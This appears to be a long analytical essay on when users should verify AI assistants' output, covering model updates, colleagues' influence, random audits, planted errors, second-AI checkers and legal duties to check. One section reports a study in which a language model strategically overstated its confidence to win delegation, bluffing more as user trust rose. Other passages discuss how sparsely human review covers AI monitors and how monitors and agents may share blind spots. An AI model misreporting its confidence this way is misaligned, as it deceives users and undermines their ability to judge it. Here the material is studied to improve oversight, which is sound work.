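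This helps her very little if she is myopic. One clean check makes her stop checking for about another 35 working days. If the assistant is bad and stays bad, she needs ten checks on average to find an error, which takes well over a year. She will now eventually learn that the assistant is bad, but the developer will probably have replaced it by then.

A patient analyst gains much more. With a discount factor of 0.99, she stopped after 25 clean checks, when her probability of "bad" was 8.5%. That probability now rises by about 0.4 percentage points a day, and a clean check lowers it by about 0.8 points. If she checks whenever it returns to the level where she last thought a check was worthwhile, she will check about one summary every two days and find a bad assistant's first error after roughly 20 working days. Her best plan would differ slightly from this rule, because what she learns also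 goes out of date.

Occasional checks can be worthwhile even if most new versions are good. Suppose only 30% of them are bad. The analyst's believed error rate then drifts towards 3.7%, and if she is myopic, she never checks again, because a check loses her 1.3 minutes on average. But a check also has a 3.7% chance of finding an error, which would raise her believed error rate to 8.3%, and each later check would then gain her about 3.3 minutes. Over the next 20 summaries alone, the expected gain from those later checks is 2.4 minutes, which is more than the first check loses. This holds only if the assistant doesn't change too fast. If the developer replaced it after every summary, she would learn nothing about the next one from a check.

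### Old trust in a new version

Some changes are easy to miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023 found large changes on several tasks. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the system described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

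New versions can also be worse at particular tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which some newer Claude models returned an empty result on a structured-data task that an older one had completed. In the same test, a database function that one model wrote passed every check on one day and failed a security check the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the system. The cause could also be chance, because the 2023 comparison also found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again.

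Predicting which answers will get worse after an update is difficult, even with access to a model's internal probabilities. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several warning signs on coding problems. A shift in the model's probabilities predicted worse answers fairly well for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but hardly better than chance for the update to Qwen3.

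Training on older models' output can carry outdated facts into a new version. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained successive generations of a small language model on facts about where 2,000 fictional people lived. Only 30% of the training text was fresh, and earlier generations had written the rest. When 40% of the facts changed between generations, models that built on their predecessors named a person's former city in 21% of cases.

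An announced update should make a user think again, but how much depends on how closely she expects the new version to resemble the old one. Take a careful analyst who made 31 clean checks and puts the probability of "bad" at 5%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the new version is of the same quality, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be good or bad. Her probability that it is bad is

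0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%,

and her believed error rate is 2.3%. If she considers only the next summary, she doesn't check it. She would do so only if she put the chance of the same quality below about 12%. For the analyst who stopped after three checks, anything below about 78% is enough. The better the old version's record, the less likely an update is to make its user look again.

An analyst who starts afresh with every version isn't safe either. If she is myopic, she will stop checking three in four bad versions, as she did the first time. At ten summaries a day, a bad version that she stops checking and that lasts five months takes up about 5,000 more minutes of her time than checking would have.

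People may not notice when an update has made an AI worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 participants correct a simulated agent that moved around a board collecting coloured balls. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent changed, and most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. They knew the new version could be worse. They recognised only 42.0% of the changes that had made the agent worse across all boards when the demonstration used the board they had just corrected the agent on, compared with 72.7% when it used a board on which the two versions differed most.

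Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to a default assumption that feedback helps. In the group whose agent changed automatically, 65% of the changes were improvements, so the assumption was right more often than not. The first demonstration was also misleading because the agent was more likely to have improved on that board than elsewhere. A user who tests a new version only on her most familiar task could be misled in the same way.

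There is little direct evidence on whether users re-test their assistants after an update. In Anthropic's usage data, the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. This hints that users did not go back to close supervision with every release, because the runs would then probably have shortened each time and recovered. But these are only the longest runs, and an average over many users can hide the few who did go back.

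Users who do get feedback eventually adapt. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes research in which people and an AI performed substantially worse together after an update, then returned to their earlier level as people revised their expectations. The paper warns that recovery may take longer when users can't see how the system's reasoning has changed, and that some may assume the latest version is better.

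### One assistant, many traps

A new task raises much the same problem as a new version. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. If error rates differ like this between tasks, a user can be right about how often the AI makes mistakes in summaries but wrong about how often it does so in citations.

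Suppose the analyst uses her assistant for ten kinds of task, its quality on each is independently good or bad with equal probability, and the cost and savings of a check are the same for every task. If she is myopic and judges each task separately, she has a 37.5% chance of being trapped on any one of them. Her chance of avoiding the trap on all ten is 0.625¹⁰, or about 1%. The longer trial of 31 clean checks raises that chance to 77%, but she has to go through the trial ten times.

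She can save effort by assuming that the tasks are related, and the arithmetic is the same as for an update. If she has made 31 clean checks of summaries and thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant is equally good at citations, she puts its error rate on citations at 2.3% and never checks one. The same assumption can also lead her to resume checking. If she stopped after three clean checks of summaries and a colleague then shows her a wrong citation, the odds that the assistant is bad at summaries rise nearly fivefold, and she starts checking summaries again too.

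Whether carrying evidence from one task to another helps her therefore depends on whether the assistant does similarly well on the tasks she considers similar. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that it often won't, because confidence gained on one task partly carried over to unrelated ones. The same paper cites research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Generalizing too widely from poor performance can lead to something like Gans's abstention trap.

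Better models don't necessarily make this easier. In Gans's comparison with a bridge, doubling the number of supports shortens the spans from two and eight metres to one and four, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones. Gans also proves that learning where an AI is reliable is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability varies sharply between similar tasks. A user may still be learning where one version is reliable when the next version makes that knowledge out of date.

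### An assistant that responds to trust

An AI's reliability may also depend on what the user believes about it. In *The Confidence Game*, an agent reports high or low confidence in each task, and the user sees the agent's results only if she delegates. The agent earns a fee whenever she does, whether or not it succeeds.

Suppose success is worth 100 to her, doing the task herself takes effort worth 30, and the fee is 10. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 80%. Suppose also that 70% of tasks are easy for the agent, with a 95% chance of success, and the rest are hard, with a 40% chance. An honest agent reports high confidence only on easy tasks, but a strategic agent may also report it on hard tasks to earn more fees.

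If half of all agents are honest and the others always claim high confidence, a high report means an 85% chance of success instead of 95%, and she still delegates. If she believes that every agent is strategic, a high report means only a 78.5% chance, so she delegates nothing, sees no results, and cannot discover an honest agent.

The paper proves that fully honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in a two-round version. If the user expected honesty, she would blame every failure after a high report on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without risk. A strategic agent bluffs on only some hard tasks if one failure would lose it the next fee and it is patient enough to care about that fee. The share it bluffs on rises with the user's trust, because a trusting user is more willing to excuse a failure. A user who tests such an agent while she is suspicious may therefore see more honest reports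 than she will get once she trusts it.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98.3% of those it would probably complete. It also bluffed more when the user's trust was higher. When the model had to judge its own chances on real mathematics questions, the incentives raised its overconfidence from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The average gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

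People can learn to discount an AI's overconfident reports. Participants in *Learning to Trust* adjusted to an AI's miscalibrated confidence over repeated rounds, but they received feedback. Discounting also can't recover information that the reports no longer contain. In *The Confidence Game*, a user who takes the measured reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent, and 71% of that loss remains even if she knows exactly how the agent bluffs.

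In the experiment, the researchers gave the model a motive to mislead. An ordinary assistant may have no such motive, although according to the paper, training on users' approval could create one. The analyst who checks a summary against the filing also has evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant's reports about itself.

### What colleagues' behaviour reveals

An analyst rarely works alone, and what she sees of her colleagues may mislead her. In Biswas's simulation, 400 users repeatedly choose whether to solve a task themselves, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Only verification shows them how good the answer was. They usually choose the option that looks best, but with some randomness.

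In Biswas's model, users with a poor AI and hard tasks verify its outputs 29.2% of the time when they ignore one another's behaviour. Verification falls to 0.4% when unchecked use becomes more attractive in proportion to how many of a user's neighbours chose it in the previous round. Users check less because their neighbours do, and this added attraction isn't evidence about the AI.

Contact between users doesn't have this effect by itself. When users learned only from their neighbours' experiences with the AI, their opinions converged, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 in all four network designs. Overreliance could change when users adopted their neighbours' opinions directly. It fell from 0.299 to 0.272 if the best-connected users started out cautious.

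A simplified version of the theory allows for a lasting trap. Let u be the share of people who use the AI unchecked, s the strength of imitation, c the advantage of being careful, and θ how reliably people choose the better option. The share settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(s × u − c))).

With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, a group in which few people skip checks at first settles at 7% skipping them, and one in which many do settles at 93%. If c falls below about 0.26, most of the first group ends up skipping checks. Raising c back to 0.3 doesn't reverse this, because c has to exceed about 0.34. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

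In the full simulation, groups that started with low trust ended up in the same place as groups that started with high trust, at every strength of imitation. Biswas attributes this to differences between users, chance, and changes in the advantage of being careful as users learn. The collapse therefore lasts only as long as the social pressure. Rothschild's shops, by contrast, can have identical customers and end up at different prices for ever. Randomness in users' choices probably matters here, because it means nobody ever stops checking completely. Biswas didn't fit the model to data, so we can't use it to judge which kind of user is closer to real people.

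Rational people can also decide never to check because others have stopped. Suppose a new analyst joins the firm and learns that a colleague with the same initial beliefs has stopped checking for good. The colleague was certain to stop if the assistant was good and had a 75% chance of stopping if it was bad. The analyst's odds of "bad" therefore fall from 1 to 0.75, below the 0.8 at which checking is worthwhile, so she never checks. The next newcomer sees two people who don't check, but the second person's choice adds no new evidence. A whole department can come to trust the assistant because one person found no errors in three checks, which economists call an information cascade.

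### Leaving the checks to others

Colleagues could share results instead. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999) studied people who face the same bandit problem and see one another's choices and payoffs. Each is tempted to let the others experiment, because everyone sees the results. But a good result may also encourage others to experiment, which gives the person who obtained it more evidence. Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps (2005) analysed a version in which a single success proves that the risky option is good. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the group stops experimenting at the same level of pessimism as a person working alone, although its members would gain more from continuing, and they do better if they take turns.

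When people check an AI, finding an error corresponds to that success, although one error isn't proof. Suppose ten analysts use the same assistant and their shared record contains ten clean checks. Whoever makes the next check loses 1.5 minutes on average. The check has a 3.5% chance of finding an error, after which each further check would gain about 3.1 minutes. Over the next ten summaries, that chance is worth 1.1 minutes to one analyst, less than the 1.5 she would lose, so she doesn't check, even though it is worth 11 minutes to all ten together.

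Sharing every result immediately can also reduce the number of checks. If the ten analysts are myopic and keep a common record from the start, they all stop after the first three clean checks, and the office's risk of stopping its checks on a bad assistant is 75%, the same as for one analyst alone. If each runs her own trial before sharing results, the chance that all ten stop is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, at least one keeps checking and can warn the rest.

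Le's model gives more reason for hope. People need to know facts, which change over time. They can find out a fact for themselves at cost c, or ask an AI that learns from what people write. Being right is worth 1. If these are the only choices, people rely on the AI until its accuracy drops to 1 − c, when asking it is no better than finding out for themselves. With c = 0.3, that accuracy is 70%, and people are no better off than without the AI. Le notes that this last result depends on everyone having the same cost.

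Now let people check an answer at a smaller cost v and find out for themselves if it is wrong. If the AI's accuracy is a, someone who accepts its answers earns a, and someone who checks earns 1 − v − (1 − a)c. The two are equal when

1 − a = v / (1 − c).

This is the checking threshold again, because a person who finds an error gains 1 − c. With v = 0.05, the AI's error rate settles at 7.1%, and people earn 0.93 on average instead of 0.70. Le proves that the outcome is stable if v is less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 here, and if the AI can reach this accuracy when everyone checks. When too few people check, errors spread into the AI's training text, which makes checking more worthwhile, so more people do it. In Biswas's simulation, by contrast, each person who stops checking makes stopping more attractive to the others.

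Checking recovers in Le's model because people move towards whichever strategy earns more. For this to happen, they must eventually be able to see that people who check are doing better. If nobody could trace a loss to an unchecked answer, a fall in the AI's accuracy wouldn't persuade anyone to start checking again. Le tested the result in simulations, not with real users. The result also requires the AI to learn from what its users write, so that each check benefits everyone. The analyst's checks may not have that benefit.

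### Published tests and reports of failures

Users can also learn from other people's checks. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the assistant on several hundred filings and establishes that it is bad. The analyst thinks there is an even chance that the result applies to her own filings, and if it doesn't, she keeps her initial belief. Her probability that the assistant is bad is then 75%, and she needs 14 clean checks in a row before she stops. By the bound derived earlier, the risk that she stops checking a bad assistant is at most 27%, compared with 75% without the report. If she had already stopped after three clean checks, she would start checking again after reading the report.

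A favourable report has the opposite effect. If the laboratory finds the assistant good, her probability of "bad" drops to 25% and her believed error rate to 3.25%, so if she is myopic she never makes a first check. She may be right to rely on the report, but if her filings differ from the laboratory's, she will not learn that from her own work.

Published scores are often a poor guide to a particular task. They are usually averages, and Gans shows that an average can understate the errors a user encounters. They may also describe an older version. In *Test Before You Deploy*, tests aimed at specific risks revealed faults that overall measures of correctness would have missed. The most useful evaluation for the analyst would test the version she is using and report error rates separately for her kind of document.

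Reports of individual failures are even weaker evidence of how often an AI fails. Suppose an assistant writes a million summaries a month and makes 10,000 errors if it is good and 100,000 if it is bad. Newspapers could find plenty of mistakes to report in either case. Such reports are more useful for showing what kinds of errors an AI makes. A user who reads that an assistant took figures from the wrong quarter knows to check the quarter the next time she opens a filing.

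She also has to act on what she learns. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants weren't confident in their own answers. Even those who had learned that the model's previous four answers were wrong switched to its next answer 61% of the time, significantly more often than chance.

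## Audits, planted errors and cheaper checks as ways out

The analyst gets stuck because whether she checks depends on what she believes about the assistant, and only a check can change that belief. A random audit prevents this. Software or a manager picks some summaries at random, and she checks those whatever she thinks of the assistant. This removes the argument's first premise, that she checks only while checking seems worth the effort.

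### How much auditing is enough

Suppose the analyst has stopped checking every summary after three clean checks but still audits 2% of them. At five minutes per check, the audits take an average of 0.1 minutes per summary. A bad assistant gets 10% of summaries wrong, so she finds its first error after 500 summaries on average. If she audits 10% of summaries, she spends 0.5 minutes per summary and finds the first error after 100. In about 92% of cases, that error is enough to make her resume checking every summary.

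The table compares her with a user who knows from the start which assistant she has. It covers 2,000 summaries, about a year's work, on the assumption that she checks every summary after finding one error.

| Share of summaries audited | Average wait for a bad assistant's first error | Expected loss over 2,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | She never finds one | 71 hours |
| 2% | 500 summaries | 19 hours |
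| 7% | 143 summaries | 10 hours |
| 10% | 100 summaries | 11 hours |
| 20% | 50 summaries | 17 hours |
| 100% | 10 summaries | 76 hours |

False alarms with a good assistant and repeated stops with a bad one would add several hours to the middle rows. The best audit rate here is about 7%. If she expected to use the same assistant for ten times as long, the best rate would be about 2%, because she would waste audits on a good assistant for longer.

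A myopic analyst would skip all of these audits if she could. After three clean checks, she expects to lose 0.14 minutes by making another, and after a long clean run she expects to lose nearly four minutes. The rule therefore works only if she isn't allowed to cancel an audit on the grounds that she trusts the assistant. She also shouldn't choose which summaries to audit, since she might pick short filings, where errors may be rarer.

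*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI in their own research. The companies would record the defects in randomly selected outputs, along with each defect's severity and how long it took to surface. The delays would also help estimate the surfacing rate, which is otherwise hard to measure.

Current human review at these companies is far from random. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that its AI agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. AI monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and people review about 50. Because the monitors choose what people see, these reviews reveal little about the problems the monitors miss. If one transcript in 1,000 contained a problem the monitors missed, and reviewers always recognised it, reviewing 50 randomly chosen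 transcripts a week would reveal one about every 20 weeks.

### Audits that become rarer

If the assistant never changes, the analyst can audit it less and less often and still be certain to find an error eventually if it is bad. Let pₙ be the probability that she audits the nth summary. With a bad assistant, she is certain to find an error if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit, but may never find one if the sum is finite. The next table gives the chance that she has still found no error from a bad assistant.

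| Probability of auditing the nth summary | Expected audits in the first 1,000 | No error found after 1,000 summaries | No error found after a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 1.6 | 84% | 84% |
| 1/n | 7.5 | 47% | 24% |
| 1/√n | 62 | 0.2% | Practically zero |

The second schedule succeeds in theory, but too slowly to help the analyst, who would retire before reaching a million summaries. With the third, she audits about 200 of the first 10,000 summaries, or 2%, and makes most of those audits early, when they are most useful.

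Any schedule in which audits keep getting rarer eventually fails if the assistant changes. After 10,000 summaries, the audit rate under the third schedule has fallen to 1%. The analyst would need about 1,000 more summaries to find a first error in a new bad version, and the developer may have replaced that version too by then. A constant rate of 2% has an 86% chance of finding an error in a bad version that lasts for 1,000 summaries, and a rate of 10% is almost certain to find one. If the developer announces every new version, the analyst can instead restart the schedule each time.

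### Policies that force learning

Harrison and colleagues designed two such rules for their myopic seller, who can get stuck at the uninformative price of 1. Under the first, she always keeps her price at least a fixed distance from 1. Under the second, she charges the myopic price except when her belief comes close to two thirds, the confounding belief at which she would stop learning. In that case, she charges an experimental price until her belief has moved away.

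Both rules keep the seller's total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. In simulations, a seller who stayed at least 0.2 away from the uninformative price lost about seven customers' worth of ideal profit, whether 2,000 or 10,000 customers had arrived. With the best settings, the second rule reduced the loss to about four customers' worth. But if the experimental price was the uninformative one, the loss after 2,000 customers was between 113 and 144 customers' worth. Similarly, an employer learns nothing about errors by requiring checks that can't find them.

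The limit on total loss doesn't carry over to the AI user. Once the seller knows her demand curve, she can stop experimenting, because charging the best price keeps giving her evidence that she is right. When the analyst's assistant is good, her best choice is to stop checking, but then she gets no more evidence. She must either spend time on audits forever or accept some risk of a permanent mistake.

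She can still keep the loss small. Suppose she plans to use the assistant for N summaries and checks them all until the odds that it is bad fall to 1 in N. By the bound derived earlier, the risk that she will stop checking a bad assistant is then at most 1 in N, which adds at most five minutes to her expected loss. If the assistant is good, she wastes about six and a half hours on the trial when N is 1,000, and only twice that when N is a million.

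### Planted errors

An audit is useful only if the auditor can recognise an error. Airports test this with threat image projection, a system that inserts prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into those of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that screeners are more likely to miss real threats because they are so rare. With the planted images, screeners see threats more often and get immediate feedback.

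Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images from one European airport, where the system added a planted image to 2.9% of bags. They compared the screeners' responses with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at finding planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of success in the covert tests.

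However, screeners found only 79% of the real items in the covert tests, a lower share than of the planted ones. A score of 90% on planted items therefore doesn't mean that a screener finds 90% of real threats. Some planted images look artificial, which explains a little of the gap. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 screeners examine 600 such images, with and without the planted item. They estimate that screeners at the airport where the images came from would miss 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7% if every one lay naturally among the other items.

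Researchers have run similar tests with AI outputs, including the simulation in which physicians missed most of the errors planted in draft messages. In *EduPanel*, where experts objected to 44% of the planted errors, the instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors. The researchers planted 26 valid errors, each of which changed the AI's original score by at least two points on a five-point scale. They left out any error that an expert couldn't verify from the video, so the detection rate for real errors may be lower.

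Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it failed visibly, but they often missed the hidden defects and still felt very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews, one user recalled that a made-up citation had prompted them to check carefully again, but it was unclear how long such an effect lasts.

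People may also be less willing to correct an AI than a person. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct the same unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had given it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers have run such tests on some monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. The proposal also points to American clinical laboratories, which must test samples for which only the regulator knows the correct results.

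### What planted errors measure

A planted-error test measures the checker. An analyst who finds 25% of planted errors would get the same score whether her assistant was excellent or terrible. To estimate the assistant's error rate, she also needs to check its real work:

error rate = share of summaries in which she finds a real error / share of planted errors she finds.

The analyst finds errors in only 2.5% of a bad assistant's summaries because her required checks miss three quarters of the errors. Now her firm plants 40 errors and she finds ten, or 25%. Dividing 2.5% by 25% gives the correct error rate of 10%. Because 40 is a small sample, the estimate could lie anywhere between about 6% and 18%, but that whole range is above her checking threshold of 5%. If the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones and she found half of them, her estimate would be only 5%.

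She also has to learn afterwards which errors were planted, or she may blame the assistant for them. Participants similarly bid less for the diagram tool of Anthis and colleagues after seeing more failures. If the analyst's firm secretly planted errors in more than about 3% of a good assistant's summaries, and she found them all, she would eventually become certain that the assistant was bad. Airport systems avoid this problem by revealing a planted image as soon as the screener reports it. The screener then has to examine the bag again without the image. Buser and colleagues argue that planted images can't replace covert tests, partly because a screener who sees threats only in planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no planted image in it.

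Planted errors can give people a reason to check, as well as measure how well they do it. The European Union requires additional training for airport screeners who score too low. Suppose the analyst's firm plants errors in 2% of summaries and each one she misses leads to 200 minutes of training. Even with an assistant she knows to be good, a check then saves her an average of one minute of rework and four minutes of training, which equals the five minutes the check takes. If the training were any longer, she would check every summary. This removes the trap, but if the assistant really is good, the firm loses four minutes of her time per summary. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* makes the milder suggestion that firms plant errors from time to time and share the results anonymously.

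### Cheaper checks

If a check takes less time, the analyst keeps checking for longer. Suppose a better display cuts a check from five minutes to two without making it less accurate. Her threshold falls from 5% to 2%, so if she is myopic, she stops after 22 clean checks in a row instead of three. Her risk of stopping with a bad assistant falls from 75% to at most 12.5%. If a check took one minute, her threshold would be 1%, the error rate of a good assistant. She would then keep checking as long as she thought there was any chance the assistant was bad.

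Showing more information next to an answer doesn't always have this effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on an AI too much. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. So a link to a 200-page filing helps less than showing the exact balance sheet line beside the figure. Even then, the analyst can see only whether the assistant copied the figure correctly, and she would still have to read the filing to discover that the summary left out a lawsuit. The same research found that people rely on an AI less if they must decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation, but the analyst would then have to write her own summary first.

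Automated tests can run on every output, whatever the user believes, so they work like an audit that takes her no time. But they find only the kinds of error they test for. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the hidden defects passed the automated checks that participants' code had to pass. A programmer who treats a passed test as a full check misreads it as the analyst misreads silence. The problem is greater for agents that act on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. For example, an agent could delete the wrong file while producing a correct report.

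### A second AI as checker

A second AI can compare every summary with its filing. Suppose it alerts the analyst to 70% of errors and never raises a false alarm. If her assistant is bad, she gets an alert about once every 14 summaries without opening any filings herself. The second AI in effect raises the surfacing rate from zero to 70%. If it also flagged 5% of correct summaries, then even after her three clean checks, a flagged summary would have a 42% chance of being wrong, so she would open the filing and find out whether it was.

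Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured how many errors such checkers find. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. He didn't measure false alarms, and the planted errors may differ from those in real papers.

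If the analyst wrongly assumes that the second AI finds every error, she still recognises a bad assistant as long as the second AI finds more than about 40% of the assistant's errors. A checker that found 71% would be good enough, but one that found 30% would gradually convince her that a bad assistant was good.

Several checkers are better than one only if they miss different errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If they miss them independently, only 9% get past both. But if both always miss the same 20% of errors, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30% overall and about 21% get past both. Adding similar checkers cannot bring this below 20%. Models trained on similar data may well share such blind spots, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* raises the same concern about AI monitors and the agents they oversee. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026)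 notes that cross-checking by several models reduces errors without eliminating them, and that someone must still check whether the AI's judgment is correct. A person could do this by auditing a few of the summaries that the second AI has passed.

An AI could also decide when a check is worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven language models on 324 simulated collaborations with stated probabilities and costs, so that the best decision at every step could be calculated. In 32 scenarios, testing a partner wasn't worth the price, but six of the seven models often paid for the test anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of these scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the best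 choice at all three steps in 96.9% of all scenarios.

These models bought too many tests, the opposite error from a person who stops checking too early. The extra tests waste money but don't cause a learning trap. But some of the models were also short-sighted. In 15 scenarios, the best first move was to accept a slightly higher immediate cost to learn about a partner from ordinary work. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the immediate saving in all 15 and Sonnet in 14. Yet Sonnet bought the useful test in all seven comparable scenarios that offered the same information as an explicit audit. So a model that readily pays for tests may still overlook what it could learn by dividing the work differently.

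### Letting colleagues see the checks

Biswas simulated users who imitate one another and compared three remedies by their effect on regret, the average loss relative to the best available choice. Cheaper checks did little. When the AI was poor, tasks were hard and users could see others using the AI unchecked, only 4% of choices were to verify.

| Change | Share of choices that were to verify | Regret |
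|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Users see how many neighbours verify | 100% | 0.07 |
| Imitation of unchecked use is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| Effort of verifying falls by three quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checks visible worked best because each person who verified encouraged others to do the same. But the comparison between remedies is unfair, because Biswas made the pull of visible checks more than three times as strong as the pull of visible unchecked use, and weaker settings led to only a partial recovery. Universal checking would also be wasteful if the AI were good, since imitation spreads checking whether or not it is needed. Making checks easier failed here because the users copied one another. The analyst, who works alone and weighs only the evidence and the effort of checking, would respond strongly to easier checks.

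### Duties to check

A law or professional rule can require checks whatever the user believes. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file a document, including one with text from a chatbot. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, also required lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its text against traditional legal sources.

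Such a rule makes people check only if they expect to be caught when they don't. Suppose the analyst's assistant is good and 10% of its errors surface. One unchecked summary in 1,000 then leads to a surfaced error, so a penalty would have to be worth about 4,000 minutes to make her check every summary. With planted errors in 2% of summaries, a penalty worth 200 minutes was enough. Sanctions like the $39,000 order against a New York lawyer may be large enough, but courts can impose them only when somebody notices the error. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer nor the trial court had caught invented cases, and the trial court's order relied on them.

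Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article, the people overseeing a system should be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. This requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

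Awareness of automation bias wouldn't free the analyst, because she could still have no evidence that her own assistant is bad. The same article contains a stronger rule for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That duty applies however much they trust the system, so it produces evidence as long as they actually check the match.

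### Does "always verify" teach people to trust AI?

Universities and employers now routinely advise people to always verify AI output. Michael Rowe (2026) objects to this advice in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*. He argues that its unstated purpose is to let students discover for themselves that AI makes mistakes. As models improve, the remaining errors become rare and plausible, so students check, find nothing and trust the AI more. They also lose the habit of checking because it brings no reward. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) similarly warns that people might stop checking altogether if AI is accurate often enough.

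If a student's checks find every error, a clean check is evidence that the AI is good, and she ought to trust it a little more. Each of the analyst's clean checks rightly lowered the odds of a bad assistant by about 9%. Her mistake, judged by her own long-term interests, was to stop checking completely after three. A student who kept auditing a small random share of outputs could come to trust the AI more and still find out if she was wrong.

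Rowe's objection is much stronger when checks are weak. If the analyst's checks catch only a quarter of errors, a clean check should lower the odds by just 2%. If she thinks she catches everything, a rule that makes her check every output only strengthens her misplaced trust. Rowe finds checking slow and often inconclusive even in fields he knows well, so students are likely to miss many errors and overestimate how many they find.

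He is also right that people may lose a habit that never benefits them. This may have happened to the testers who approved more dangerous commands later in a session. If an AI makes one error in 1,000 outputs and each error wastes 100 minutes, a five-minute check isn't worthwhile, so losing the habit does no harm. Losing it is serious if each error does a hundred times as much harm.

Rowe recommends teaching students which claims they can check independently, and having them practise where checking is rewarded. Planted errors could provide that reward. If 2% of outputs contained planted errors, a student who caught them all would find one about every 50 checks, instead of one real error every 1,000. If the teacher revealed the planted errors afterwards, the student would also learn how many she had missed.
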